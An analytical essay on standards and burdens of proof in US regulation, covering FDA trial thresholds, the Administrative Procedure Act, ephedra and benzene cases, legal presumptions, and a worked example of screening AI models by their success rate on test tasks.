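They also apply the idea to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), assuming trials costing $50 million in total. The FDA has traditionally expected two successful trials, which a placebo would pass about once in 1,600 attempts. Submitting a placebo would lose money on average, even if approval were worth $10 billion. If one success in two trials were enough, a placebo would pass 4.94 percent of the time, and the company would gain $444 million on average. The FDA is usually stricter, but it approved the drug aducanumab (Aduhelm) after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one.

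These figures probably overstate the temptation. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for doubtful drugs. A book review in The Cancer Letter adds the cost of earlier trials. If a company starts with 400 ineffective drugs and 360 fail in mid-stage trials, it will have spent about $2.7 billion by the time one of the other 40 passes the final stage.

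Companies also seldom know that a drug is worthless. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) considers companies that have only a belief about whether their drug works, and recommends an alpha strictly below cost divided by profit. This limits the share of approved drugs that are worthless. If a trial costs $50 million and approval brings a $1 billion profit, a company applies only if it sees at least a 5 percent chance of approval. With an alpha of 1 percent, the chance that the drug is worthless and passes is at most 1 percent. So if companies' beliefs are accurate on average, at most a fifth of approved drugs will be worthless. With an alpha of 5 percent, the same calculation would allow every approved drug to be worthless.

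### Cheap tests, repeated tests and withdrawal

The cost-over-profit rule works badly when a test is cheap. Suppose the 200-task test of an AI model costs $100,000 and releasing the model is worth $1 billion. The alpha needed for deterrence is then one in 10,000. If the developer bears the burden at 95 percent confidence, a model with a true rate of 55 percent passes about once in a thousand tests. That chance of earning $1 billion is worth $1 million, ten times the cost of the test. Unless failure has other consequences, the developer has a reason to submit a model it knows is over the limit.

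Repeated attempts make this worse only if they are cheap. If a company must pay the full cost each time, a gamble that loses money on average still does so when repeated. In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus reach a similar conclusion about trials that test several claims. Alpha can stay the same if the cost rises in proportion to the number of claims, but the regulator should divide alpha among the claims if one fixed payment covers them all. For example, a $50 million trial that tests five claims, each worth $1 billion, would need an alpha of 1 percent per claim.

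A regulator can also reduce the profit from a worthless product by withdrawing approval later. If a drug would earn $200 million a year for five years, withdrawal after one year cuts the profit from $1 billion to $200 million, and the deterring alpha for a $50 million trial rises from 5 to 25 percent. This requires someone to keep collecting evidence after approval. The FDA's accelerated pathway allows companies to sell a drug while that evidence accumulates.

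It also matters who controls the research. The economists Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani, whose work Tetenov summarises briefly, consider a company that invests in research step by step while the regulator controls only approval. Both hold the same beliefs about the product, so the company has no private knowledge for a test to reveal. The approval rule matters here because it affects how much research the company pays for. Bates and colleagues instead let a company with private knowledge gather data in stages and stop whenever it likes. They show that a regulator can still prevent worthless products from being profitable on average by limiting how much the company may earn after each stage.

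### The best alpha for each disease

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, instead choose alpha by the harm to patients. Approving an ineffective drug exposes patients to side effects for no benefit, and rejecting an effective one leaves them with the disease. They estimate the severity of each disease from US data for 2010 and assign a probability that a new drug works. They also count the patients who receive ineffective treatment during the trial and those whom the decision affects afterwards. They then find the combination of alpha and trial size that minimises total expected harm.

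They apply this method to 25 of the 30 leading causes of death in the United States. The table below compares four of their results with the conventional 2.5 percent. The last column shows how profitable a worthless drug would have to be, under Tetenov's rule, to justify a single $50 million trial.

| Disease | Best alpha for patients | Profit at which a worthless drug breaks even |
|---|---|---|
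| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% | $179 million |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% | $301 million |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 8.1% | $617 million |
| Conventional standard | 2.5% | $2 billion |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% | $4.2 billion |

Pancreatic cancer kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, so taking an ineffective drug harms them much less than missing an effective one. In a revised analysis, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2017) estimate that the optimal false-positive rate for drug trials is 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

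The method takes the supply of drugs as given. Bates and colleagues worry that a much higher alpha would encourage companies to test unpromising drugs, and the table suggests that they are right. At an alpha of 27.9 percent, even a modestly profitable drug would be worth submitting as a gamble. An opinion piece from FEE, a free-market advocacy group, also objects to the fixed supply, but argues that the study underestimates the drawbacks of strictness because larger trials are more expensive. Both effects are plausible. A regulator who thinks that bad candidates greatly outnumber good ones could use the lower of two alphas, the one that is best for patients and the one that deters worthless applications. For a pancreatic cancer drug with a $50 million trial and a $1 billion profit, that would be 5 percent.

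### What the regulator would need to know

The main objection to all these models is that regulators seldom know the quantities in them. To use Kaplow's, a lawmaker must estimate how many people are close to the margin, how much they gain and how a new threshold would change their chances in court. Kaplow admits that this evidence is hard to find, but replies that a preponderance standard requires almost the same information. The probability that a defendant did harm depends partly on how many harmful and harmless acts come to court, which depends on how many people the law has already deterred or chilled. Kaplow's model adds only the size of the harm, which courts often have to estimate when they set damages. Kaplow also argues that ease of use is a poor defence of a rule that ignores welfare, since flipping a coin would be even easier.

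The reply is only partly convincing. A court can learn something about the mix of cases from those it has already heard, but much less about how people would respond to a threshold that no court has tried. Regulators face a similar problem when they screen products. Tetenov points out that a regulator whose test deters applicants never sees the ones who stayed away, so it cannot tell how many bad products a weaker test would attract.

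Costs and profits are easier to measure, though still uncertain. Published cost estimates for final-stage drug trials range from a median of $20 million in direct costs to an average of $314 million including the cost of capital. For a drug worth $1 billion, these figures give deterring alphas of 2 and 31.4 percent. A regulator can narrow the range by requiring the company's accounts for the trial, but the expected profit is harder to check because the company has a reason to understate it.

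Bates and colleagues propose letting the company choose among combinations of a test and a cap on profits, as long as a worthless product would earn no more on average than the trial cost. For a $50 million trial, the company could choose an alpha of 5 percent with a cap of $1 billion, or 10 percent with a cap of $500 million. A company that expects to earn only $500 million would choose the easier test, so the regulator doesn't have to know the expected profit in advance. However, the regulator must have the power to cap profits, which the FDA lacks.

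## Deciding who must prove it: enforcement and licensing by US agencies

A standard of proof sets how convincing the evidence must be, but not who must supply it. When a US statute doesn't specify who bears that burden, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, often does. Section 556(d) places the burden of proof on "the proponent of a rule or order" unless another statute provides otherwise (National Archives, *Administrative Procedure Act*). An agency that wants to fine a company is proposing an order, so it must prove its case. A company applying for a licence is also proposing an order and must prove that it qualifies.

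The word "proponent" is ambiguous. While the APA was a bill, two New York bar associations objected that in a licensing hearing the applicant is the proponent of an order granting the licence, but the agency is the proponent of an order refusing it. The Supreme Court has since looked at which party is asking for something, which in licensing is the applicant. The default also covers only formal hearings, in which the agency decides on a closed record of testimony and documents. Agencies write most regulations and make many other decisions by simpler procedures, so a drafter who wants a particular party to bear the burden should name that party in the statute.

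### Ties and missing evidence

For many years, the US Department of Labor applied a "true doubt" rule to certain injury benefit claims, under which the worker won if the evidence was evenly balanced. Andrew Ondecko, who had been a coal miner for 31 years, claimed that black lung disease had disabled him. An administrative law judge, the official who hears such cases within an agency, found the two sides' evidence equally convincing, so Ondecko won.

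The Supreme Court struck down the rule by six votes to three in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). Justice O'Connor reasoned that by 1946 lawyers understood "burden of proof" to mean the burden of persuasion, so a party who asks for benefits must lose when the evidence is evenly balanced. Justice Souter, dissenting, pointed to the congressional reports on the bill, which described a duty to come forward with evidence and stated that both sides could bear it. The reports seem to fit Souter's reading better, since the burden of persuasion on an issue can fall on only one side, but the majority relied on the words Congress enacted. Since then, an agency to which section 556(d) applies cannot shift the burden of persuasion on its own authority to help a group it favours. Congress can, and it can also help claimants with presumptions, as it had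 done for miners.

The Court had already held in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981) that section 556(d) requires the proponent to prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, had found that Steadman, a manager of several mutual funds, committed fraud, and had barred him from the investment advice business for life. He argued that such a severe penalty called for clear and convincing evidence. The Court disagreed, relying on a House report's instruction that agencies weigh the evidence and "decide in accordance with the preponderance".

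Justice Powell dissented, arguing that courts had traditionally required clear and convincing evidence of fraud, and that losing a profession is worse than many criminal penalties that require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Kaplan's formula supports Powell, since a lifetime ban makes a false finding much more harmful. The majority did not dispute this, but replied that the choice of standard belonged to Congress.

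With a preponderance standard, moving the burden changes the result only when the evidence is evenly balanced. The Supreme Court observed in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) that "very few cases will be in evidentiary equipoise", but *Schaffer* was one of them. Brian Schaffer's parents thought the school district's special education plan for him was inadequate, and they sought the cost of a private school. An administrative law judge found the evidence close, put the burden on the parents, and ruled for the district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the same judge found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents because they were the party seeking relief.

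The same was true of the 200-task example, but that example assumed that somebody had run the test. Suppose that 10 of 100 new products are dangerous and nobody has studied any of them. If the government bears the burden, it can prove nothing and all 100 stay on sale, including the 10 dangerous ones, so consumer's risk is 100 percent. If the makers bear the burden, all 100 stay off the market, including the 90 safe ones, so producer's risk is 100 percent. Once someone has studied the products well, the two rules give almost the same results. Under a preponderance standard, the burden therefore mainly decides who pays for the evidence and what happens until it exists.

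Access to the evidence also matters. The parents in Schaffer argued that the schools should bear the burden because the schools knew far more than they did. The Court replied that Congress had addressed this in other ways, by letting parents inspect the school's records, obtain an independent evaluation at public expense and recover their legal fees if they won. That reasoning depends on those rights, since a party that bears the burden without them may lose only because its opponent holds the facts.

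### Prohibition rules and permission rules

A prohibition rule allows conduct until the government proves that it exceeded a limit, while a permission rule bars conduct until the applicant proves that it stays within a limit. US law uses both, sometimes for products sold on the same pharmacy shelf.

| Type of rule | Subject and statute | Who must prove what | Standard | Error the rule favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
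| Prohibition | Dietary supplements (Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act, 1994) | The government must prove that a supplement is adulterated, for example because it poses an unreasonable risk | Preponderance | Harmful supplements stay on sale |
| Prohibition | Workplace exposure limits (Occupational Safety and Health Act, 1970) | The agency must prove that present exposure poses a significant risk | More likely than not | Workers go on breathing a harmful substance |
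| Permission | New drugs (Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938, amended 1962) | The company must prove that the drug is safe and works | Adequate safety tests, and well-controlled trials of effectiveness | Useful drugs arrive late or never |
| Permission | Food additives (same act, amended 1958) | The company must prove that the additive is safe in its intended use | Reasonable certainty of no harm | Harmless additives stay out of food |
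| Permission | Nuclear power plants (Atomic Energy Act, 1954) | The applicant must prove that the plant can run without endangering the public | Reasonable assurance of safety | Safe plants stand idle or go unbuilt |

Workplace limits differ slightly from the other prohibition rule because the agency must justify the limit itself before it can accuse any employer of exceeding it. For nuclear plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 2.325 Burden of proof* places the burden on the applicant unless the officer presiding at the hearing orders otherwise.

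A product's legal category can matter more than the evidence about its safety, because the category can determine who bears the burden of proof. In the early 1990s, the FDA tried to seize black currant oil that companies were selling in capsules. It argued that the oil was a food additive because it was an ingredient of the capsule. The FDA had not shown that the oil harmed anyone, but an additive is illegal until its maker proves it safe. Two federal appeals courts rejected the argument in 1993, and one of them saw it as a way to shift the burden of proof to the manufacturer. In 1994 Congress excluded the ingredients of dietary supplements from the definition of a food additive and gave the government the burden of proof on every element of its case.

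### Ephedra

Ephedra soon became a difficult case under the 1994 act. The plant contains ephedrine, a stimulant that raises heart rate and blood pressure, and companies sold extracts of it as supplements for weight loss and energy. The maker of a new weight-loss drug would have had to run trials before selling it, but makers of ephedra supplements did not have to show that their products were safe. No law required them to tell the FDA when customers fell ill.

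In 1997 the FDA proposed to ban supplements with 8 milligrams or more of ephedrine and similar compounds per serving, relying largely on reports of heart attacks, strokes and deaths among users. Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office, concluded in 1999 that these reports did not adequately support the proposed dose limits, and the FDA withdrew most of the proposal the next year. Metabolife, a leading seller, had been collecting health complaints from its customers, but it did not hand over its records of more than 14,000 complaints to the FDA until 2002.

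A 2003 review by the research organisation RAND found that people who took ephedra or ephedrine lost about 0.9 kilograms a month more than people who took a placebo, at least for the first few months. They were also two to three times as likely to have side effects such as palpitations, vomiting and psychiatric symptoms. Even taken together, the trials were too small to detect serious harms that affect fewer than about one user in a thousand. If a supplement causes a stroke in one user in 10,000, a million users would suffer about 100 strokes, but there is a 74 percent chance that a trial that gives it to 3,000 people would record none.

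The FDA banned ephedra supplements in 2004, a year after the death of Steve Bechler, a baseball pitcher who had been taking one. It interpreted "unreasonable risk" as a risk that outweighs the product's benefits, and found that modest, short-term weight loss did not justify a danger to the heart. Nutraceutical, a company that sold low-dose products, sued. A federal judge in Utah ruled in 2005 that the FDA had not proved its case against doses of 10 milligrams a day or less. The judge also thought that weighing benefits would force companies to prove that a supplement worked before they could sell it. The appeals court reversed the ruling in *Nutraceutical Corp. v. Von Eschenbach* (2006), holding that the FDA had justified a complete ban by a preponderance of the evidence.

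The standard of proof was probably not the main obstacle, since the FDA eventually met it without a trial large enough to measure the risk of strokes. The delay came mostly from the lack of evidence, which the sellers had little reason to produce and no duty to share. Congress required supplement makers to report serious adverse events only at the end of 2006, more than two years after ephedra came off the market. A rule requiring approval before sale would have kept ephedra off the market from the start. It would also have kept out many harmless herbal products, because a company that cannot patent a common plant may never earn back the cost of a trial.

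### Benzene and the risk that nobody had measured

An agency that lacks evidence of harm may presume it and require industry to disprove it. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) did this with benzene, a chemical used in fuels, solvents and rubber manufacturing. Benzene causes leukaemia at high concentrations, but in the 1970s there were few useful data on exposure at or below the existing limit of 10 parts per million (ppm). OSHA assumed that any substance known to cause cancer was dangerous at every dose unless industry proved otherwise. In 1978 it lowered the limit to 1 ppm, which it considered the lowest feasible level.

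The U.S. Supreme Court overturned OSHA's new benzene limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. Justice Stevens's lead opinion required OSHA to show that long-term exposure to 10 ppm more likely than not presents a significant risk to health. Stevens noted that Congress had required industry to prove safety in some other laws on toxic substances, but not in this one. Only three of the nine justices joined the passage that set this standard of proof. A fourth agreed that OSHA had exceeded its power by placing the burden on industry, and a fifth voted against the limit on other grounds. OSHA has nevertheless used the significant-risk test ever since.

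OSHA had to be more than 50 percent sure that the risk was large enough to count as significant, but it did not have to show that any worker would probably get leukaemia. Stevens suggested that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death significant, whereas a one-in-a-billion chance clearly would not be. OSHA could also lean towards overprotection when interpreting the data, as long as reputable scientists supported its assumptions. A legislature worried about unlikely disasters can likewise keep the ordinary civil standard of proof and set a very low threshold for the risk that must be proved. For example, it could restrict an AI model if the model more likely than not creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe.

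OSHA might even have won by using its opponents' figures. Industry witnesses had calculated that existing exposure would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that comes to 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, half the one-in-1,000 risk in Stevens's example. OSHA refused to rely on the estimate and never decided whether a risk of that size was significant.

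OSHA had also banned skin contact with benzene, although an expert testified that a simple test would show whether the skin absorbs it. The appeals court thought that OSHA should have obtained the result before making factories change how they worked. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because OSHA had found no significant risk, and did not decide whether the agency had to run the test. The episode shows the practical weakness of presuming harm, which is that an agency that wins when evidence is missing has little reason to look for it, even when a simple test would provide it.

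After the ruling, OSHA estimated the risk, and in 1987 it adopted the 1 ppm limit again. It calculated that a working lifetime at 10 ppm would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers. If that estimate is even roughly right, the nine years between the two rules were a serious false negative for anyone exposed near the old limit. In its next major case on exposure limits, in 1981, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld most of OSHA's limits on cotton dust, which causes lung disease, and ruled that the agency did not have to show that the limits' benefits justified their costs.

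### What an applicant may have to show

Under a permission rule, the agency doesn't have to prove harm, but it must still judge whether the applicant's evidence is good enough. A 2009 law bars companies from selling a new tobacco product without the FDA's authorisation. The applicant must show that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health", the requirement at issue in *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C.* (2024). For e-cigarettes, this involves comparing the number of smokers who would switch to a less harmful product with the number of people, especially teenagers, who would start using nicotine.

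In 2021 the FDA refused more than a million applications to sell flavoured e-cigarettes, according to the law firm Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025). It wanted a randomised trial, a study that followed users over time, or other good evidence that sweet and fruit flavours helped adult smokers more than tobacco flavour did. Its earlier guidance had suggested that applicants would probably not need long-term studies. A federal appeals court decided that the FDA had changed its requirements after companies applied, which it called a "surprise switcheroo", and set aside the refusals.

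The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that decision in April 2025. It found the refusals sufficiently consistent with the FDA's guidance, which had avoided committing the agency to any particular kind of study. In a short concurrence quoted in Howe (2025), *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*, Justice Sotomayor saw the guidance's vagueness as reasonable flexibility about what forms of evidence would suffice. The FDA had also told companies that their plans for keeping the products away from teenagers were important, but then had not read them. The Court found that the appeals court had used the wrong test to decide whether this mistake was harmless, and sent the case back (SCOTUSblog, *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*).

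The ruling confirms that an agency may develop its requirements one application at a time. The law professor Erika Lietzan, in The Regulatory Review's *Nothing to See Here, Move Along* (2025), accepts that this was already the law but thinks it undermines the rule of law, because companies have to piece the requirements together from what they can learn about individual decisions. Tetenov's model of approval suggests another problem, since a test can deter worthless products only if companies know it in advance. If applicants learn the test only when they fail it, companies with good products cannot tell how much evidence to collect, and companies with bad ones may apply anyway. When a product is new and nobody yet knows which studies are informative, an agency needs some freedom to revise its published criteria as knowledge improves, but that hardly justifies leaving them vague.

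### Who finds the facts, and who checks them

The standard of proof applies to whoever first decides the facts. A court that later reviews an agency's decision uses a standard of review, which determines how wrong the agency must be before the court will intervene. Lawyers confuse the two partly because both can involve the phrase "substantial evidence". In section 556(d), according to *Steadman*, the phrase requires the agency to follow the weight of the evidence. In the APA's provision on judicial review, it means only enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion. US drug law uses the phrase in a third sense, for well-controlled trials from which qualified experts could conclude that a drug works.

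Suppose an agency may restrict an AI model if its true success rate is more likely than not above 50 percent. The agency's graders count 103 successes in 200 tasks, but the developer argues they wrongly passed six, which would leave 97, fewer than half. The agency believes its graders and restricts the model. A judge reviewing the record must uphold the decision if a reasonable person could have believed the graders, even if the judge thinks the developer is probably right. If the agency had believed the developer, the judge might have had to uphold that decision too. In close cases, the outcome therefore depends on the agency's view of the facts, and appeals will correct few of its mistakes.

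Courts routinely defer to agencies' factual findings. The D.C. Circuit (2008) treated the SEC's factual findings about another barred investment adviser as conclusive if substantial evidence supported them. Courts give less weight to an agency's view of the law. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), they have had to interpret ambiguous statutes for themselves. A judge would therefore decide independently what "significant risk" means, but would still usually defer to the agency on whether a chemical poses one. Congress can also withdraw deference on the facts, as it did when it told courts to decide afresh whether a dietary supplement is adulterated.

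The Constitution sometimes prevents an agency from making the first decision in a case. The SEC had accused George Jarkesy and his investment firm of fraud, tried the case before its own administrative law judge and imposed a civil penalty of $300,000. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a defendant facing such a penalty for fraud has a right to a jury. Dvoretzky, Rider-Longmaid and colleagues (2024) explain that the decision depended on the purpose of the penalties, which was to punish and deter, as in the suits that juries have traditionally decided. The Court also refused to apply an exception for "public rights", a class of disputes that Congress may assign to agencies.

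*Jarkesy* did not change the standard of proof, but the SEC now has to persuade jurors who had no part in bringing the case, and it can no longer rely on courts deferring to its findings. Appeals courts disagreed in 2025 about how far the ruling extends. The Federal Communications Commission had fined mobile phone companies for mishandling customers' location data. One court threw out a $57 million fine against AT&T because the agency had acted as prosecutor, jury and judge. Two others upheld similar fines against Verizon and T-Mobile, reasoning that the companies could have refused to pay and received a jury trial when the government sued to collect. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to decide the question.

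Refusing a licence is different, because the purpose is to prevent harm and the applicant pays no penalty. *Jarkesy* therefore probably does not give a rejected applicant the right to a jury. An agency could then decide for itself whether a developer has earned permission to release a model, and courts would defer to its findings, but it would have to convince a jury before fining the same developer for releasing the model without permission.

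## Separating the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade

Prohibition and permission rules usually give one party the whole burden of proof. A rule can instead split it. One party must first produce enough evidence to raise an issue, and the other must then answer it. If doubt remains, the party with the burden of persuasion loses, and that need not be the party that went first. US law uses such sequences in employment discrimination suits and when agencies try to take pesticides and drugs off the market.

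### Presumptions and Rule 301

Courts usually separate the two duties by using a presumption. Once a party has shown one fact, the court must treat another as established unless the opponent rebuts it. Thompson (1976), in *Presumptions and the New Rules of Evidence in Minnesota*, gives the example of a letter. Proof that someone correctly addressed, stamped and posted it raises a presumption that it arrived, probably because the post is reliable and delivery is hard to prove directly.

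Suppose an insurer must prove that a customer received a cancellation notice, and it shows that it posted the notice. If the customer offers no evidence, the judge treats delivery as established. If the customer testifies that the notice never came, the jury must decide whether it did.

Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975, governs the effect of most presumptions in federal civil cases. A presumption obliges the opponent to produce evidence but doesn't shift the burden of persuasion. If an insurer has to prove that a customer received a letter, proof of posting can raise a presumption of delivery, but the insurer still loses if the jurors find both sides equally convincing. The customer doesn't need much evidence to rebut the presumption. In the Idaho Rules of Evidence, *Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* requires only enough for reasonable people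 to conclude that the presumed fact is false. Once the customer has produced that evidence, jurors no longer have to assume delivery, though a federal judge may still tell them that they may infer it from posting.

### Thayer's and Morgan's views

Rule 301 follows the legal scholar James Bradley Thayer, whose 1898 treatise treated presumptions as a way to decide who must produce evidence. Lawyers call this the "bursting bubble" theory because the presumption disappears once the opponent produces enough evidence, even if the jury does not believe that evidence. Edmund Morgan, a later evidence scholar, argued that a presumption should also move the burden of persuasion. The customer would then have to convince the jury that the letter never arrived, and would lose if the evidence were evenly balanced. Morgan argued that lawmakers create presumptions for much the same reasons of fairness, policy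 and probability that they have for assigning the burden of persuasion. A presumption does little to serve those reasons if a single unbelievable witness can remove it.

The committee that drafted the federal rules sided with Morgan, and the Supreme Court approved its draft. The House of Representatives preferred a compromise in which the presumption would count as evidence. The Senate objected that this would confuse jurors, who would have to weigh a rule of law against a witness's testimony, and pointed out that California had repealed a similar rule after it had caused trouble for 93 years. Congress enacted the Senate's version, which adopted Thayer's view.

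Thompson considers it the easiest version to apply. The customer might deny both that the insurer posted the letter and that it arrived. A judge who follows Morgan must then tell jurors that the insurer has to prove it posted the letter, but that if it does, the customer has to prove the letter never arrived. Thompson doubts that jurors would fully understand this instruction.

States have made different choices. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 301* follows Morgan, while the Hawaii Revised Statutes, in *Presumptions in civil proceedings*, provide for both kinds of presumption. California also has both, and gives the stronger effect to presumptions that serve a social policy, such as upholding marriages. A 1953 model code instead gave the stronger effect to presumptions based on probability. California's choice seems better. If posting a letter makes delivery likely, jurors can still take that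 into account after the presumption has gone, but a presumption that rests only on policy may leave them with no such evidence.

The Constitution may also limit the burden a presumption can place on the opposing party. In 1910 the Supreme Court upheld a Mississippi law that presumed negligence when a train injured someone, partly because the railroad only had to produce some evidence to the contrary. In 1929 it struck down a Georgia law that made the railroad prove it had taken care, finding no rational connection between a collision at a crossing and anyone's negligence. The federal drafting committee thought this limit had since disappeared in civil cases, because in 1959 the Court readily applied a state rule that required an insurer to prove that a death was suicide.

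A US statute could presume that an AI model is dangerous based on an easily measured fact, much as EU law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities based on the computing power used to train it. If the statute did not specify the presumption's effect, Rule 301 would require the developer to produce evidence in federal court, but the government would still have the burden of persuasion.

### Cancelling a pesticide

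The Federal Rules of Evidence do not govern agency hearings, and some agencies divide the two duties the other way round. A company generally needs a registration from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a pesticide in the United States. Under the EPA's hearing rules, in *Title 40* of the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, whoever proposes cancelling a registration, usually the EPA, must go first and present an affirmative case. Whoever supports the registration, usually the company that holds it, bears the burden of persuasion throughout.

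Suppose the EPA presents field studies suggesting that a pesticide harms birds more than its benefits justify, and the company answers with studies suggesting the opposite. If the judge finds the two sets equally convincing, the company loses its registration. If the EPA had presented nothing, the company would not have had to respond. Doubt therefore counts against the company only once the EPA has made its case.

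The EPA needed Congress's permission to divide the duties this way, and courts have read the pesticide statute as giving it. The duties are divided the same way at the faster hearings where the EPA seeks to suspend a pesticide. But once the EPA has cancelled a pesticide, according to the eCFR, an applicant who wants the decision reversed must present its case first, bears the burden of proof, and needs substantial new evidence.

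### Withdrawing approval of a drug

Under the FDA's hearing rules, reproduced by FindLaw, a company that contests the withdrawal of its drug has the burden of proving that the drug is safe and effective, as it did when it first applied. But the FDA must first give a good reason for reopening the question.

In October 2000, the FDA's veterinary centre proposed to withdraw Baytril, an antibiotic that Bayer sold for chickens and turkeys. The centre thought the drug produced resistant strains of *Campylobacter*, a bacterium that people catch from poultry. According to the FDA's *Final Decision of the Commissioner* (2005), the centre had to produce evidence that reasonably raised "serious questions" about whether the drug was safe, but it did not have to show that Baytril had harmed human health. Bayer then had to demonstrate that the drug was safe, and the commissioner found that Bayer had not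 done so.

Bayer had argued that the centre must prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence. The commissioner replied that Bayer was confusing the standard of proof with the burden of persuasion. A preponderance was the standard for findings of fact, such as whether resistant bacteria pass from poultry to people, but Bayer still had to persuade him that the drug was safe. The wording of the statute mattered because it allows withdrawal on two separate grounds: when new evidence means that a drug "is not shown to be safe", and when evidence shows that a drug is unsafe. Only the second ground requires the agency to demonstrate harm.

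The FDA can move to withdraw approval of a human drug when new information, considered with the original evidence, leaves too little evidence that the drug works. It relied on this ground in its *Proposal to Withdraw Marketing Approval; Notice of Opportunity for a Hearing* (2026) for Tavneos, a drug for a rare disease in which the immune system attacks blood vessels. The first analysis of the main trial, which had 331 patients, found no statistically significant advantage in keeping patients in remission. Staff who knew which treatment each patient had received then picked nine patients for reassessment. The reassessment moved five Tavneos patients into the remission group, which made the result significant. According to the FDA, the developer submitted only the second analysis.

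Amgen, which bought the developer in 2022, replied in July (Amgen, 2026) that the reassessment was proper, and that a new blinded review of the trial and later studies of patients support the drug. It asked for a ruling in its favour or a hearing. To get a hearing, Amgen must show a genuine and substantial dispute about the facts, so it could lose before any hearing. At a hearing, Amgen would have to prove that Tavneos works, and the FDA would not have to prove that it doesn't. The FDA also alleges that the application contained untrue statements, which it would presumably have to prove itself, because the special rule on burdens covers only safety and effectiveness. Kansteiner (2026), in *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol*, reports that the European Union revoked its authorisation in August.

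Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, shows how the burden of persuasion can affect the outcome. The FDA approved it in 2011 on condition that the company run another trial. That trial, nearly four times as large as the first, found no significant benefit. The manufacturer, Covis, argued that the women in the second trial had been at lower risk. Witten (2023) records in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* that the FDA's advisers were asked in 2022 whether the evidence demonstrated that Makena was effective. Thirteen voted no, one voted yes and one abstained. Had they been asked whether the evidence proved Makena ineffective, Covis's argument might have persuaded more of them. The FDA withdrew approval in 2023, about two and a half years after proposing to.

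### A cheap screen followed by a stricter test

These procedures resemble a quick screen followed by a stricter test. A product is presumed safe at the screen unless there is some evidence against it. Once flagged, it is presumed dangerous unless its maker proves otherwise.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 products are dangerous. An agency's screen flags 80 percent of the dangerous products and 20 percent of the safe ones. The maker of each flagged product must then pay for a full study. The study wrongly clears 5 percent of dangerous products (the consumer's risk) and wrongly stops 10 percent of safe ones (the producer's risk).

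The screen flags 80 dangerous products and 180 safe ones. The study wrongly clears 4 of the 80 dangerous products. The screen missed another 20, so 24 dangerous products stay on sale. The study also wrongly stops 18 of the 180 safe products. The table compares these results with those of other rules.

| Rule | Full studies | Dangerous products wrongly cleared | Safe products wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
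| Screen only, and every flagged product is banned | 0 | 20 | 180 |
| Screen, then full study | 260 | 24 | 18 |
| Loose screen that flags every product, then full study | 1,000 | 5 | 90 |
| Strict screen that flags 20% of dangerous products and 1% of safe ones, then full study | 29 | 81 | 1 |

If the screen misses a share m of dangerous products and the study wrongly clears a share c of those it examines, the chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous product is m + (1 − m)c. Here that is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 24 percent. Even a perfect study would leave 20 dangerous products on sale, because nobody would study the ones the screen missed.

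A safe product is wrongly stopped only if it fails both the screen and the study. If the screen flags a share f of safe products and the study would stop a share r of safe products, the overall chance of wrongly stopping one is f × r, which is 0.20 × 0.10, or 2 percent. A drafter can therefore accept many false alarms from the screen to miss fewer dangerous products. This calculation assumes that errors in the two stages are unrelated. If the same flaw caused errors in both, the study could stop as many as 90 of 900 safe products instead of 18.

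The 200-task test of an AI model could also serve as a screen. Suppose the government flags any model that scores above 50 percent, and the developer must then show with 95 percent confidence, on 800 new tasks, that the true rate is below 50 percent. A dangerous model with a true rate of 55 percent gets through about 8 percent of the time, almost always because the screen fails to flag it. A harmless model with a true rate of 45 percent has about an 8 percent chance of being flagged and then a 12 percent chance of failing the longer test, so it is wrongly stopped about 1 percent of the time. If the government instead flags scores above 47 percent, the dangerous model gets through only about 1 percent of the time, and the harmless one is stopped about 3 percent of the time.

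### Screens that are too loose or too strict

If the screen flags every product, the agency no longer has to produce any evidence, and all 1,000 makers must pay for a study, as they would under a permission rule. This could happen if a bare allegation or an unverified complaint were enough to make a company answer. The FDA's duty to provide a reasonable basis for its questions guards against this. The loose screen does clear fewer dangerous products than the moderate screen. Leaving aside the cost of 740 extra studies, it does less harm if wrongly clearing a dangerous product is more than about 3.8 times as bad as wrongly stopping a safe one. A legislature that weighs the errors this way could simply adopt a permission rule.

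A screen that is too strict leaves most dangerous products unexamined. In the last row of the table, the agency must come close to proving danger before a maker has to answer, so 80 of the 100 dangerous products never reach the study, which has little effect even though it is as accurate as before. An agency is especially likely to fail at this stage when the company holds the evidence, as Metabolife did with its customers' complaints about ephedra. A duty to report such complaints would help the agency meet its burden of production without lowering that burden.

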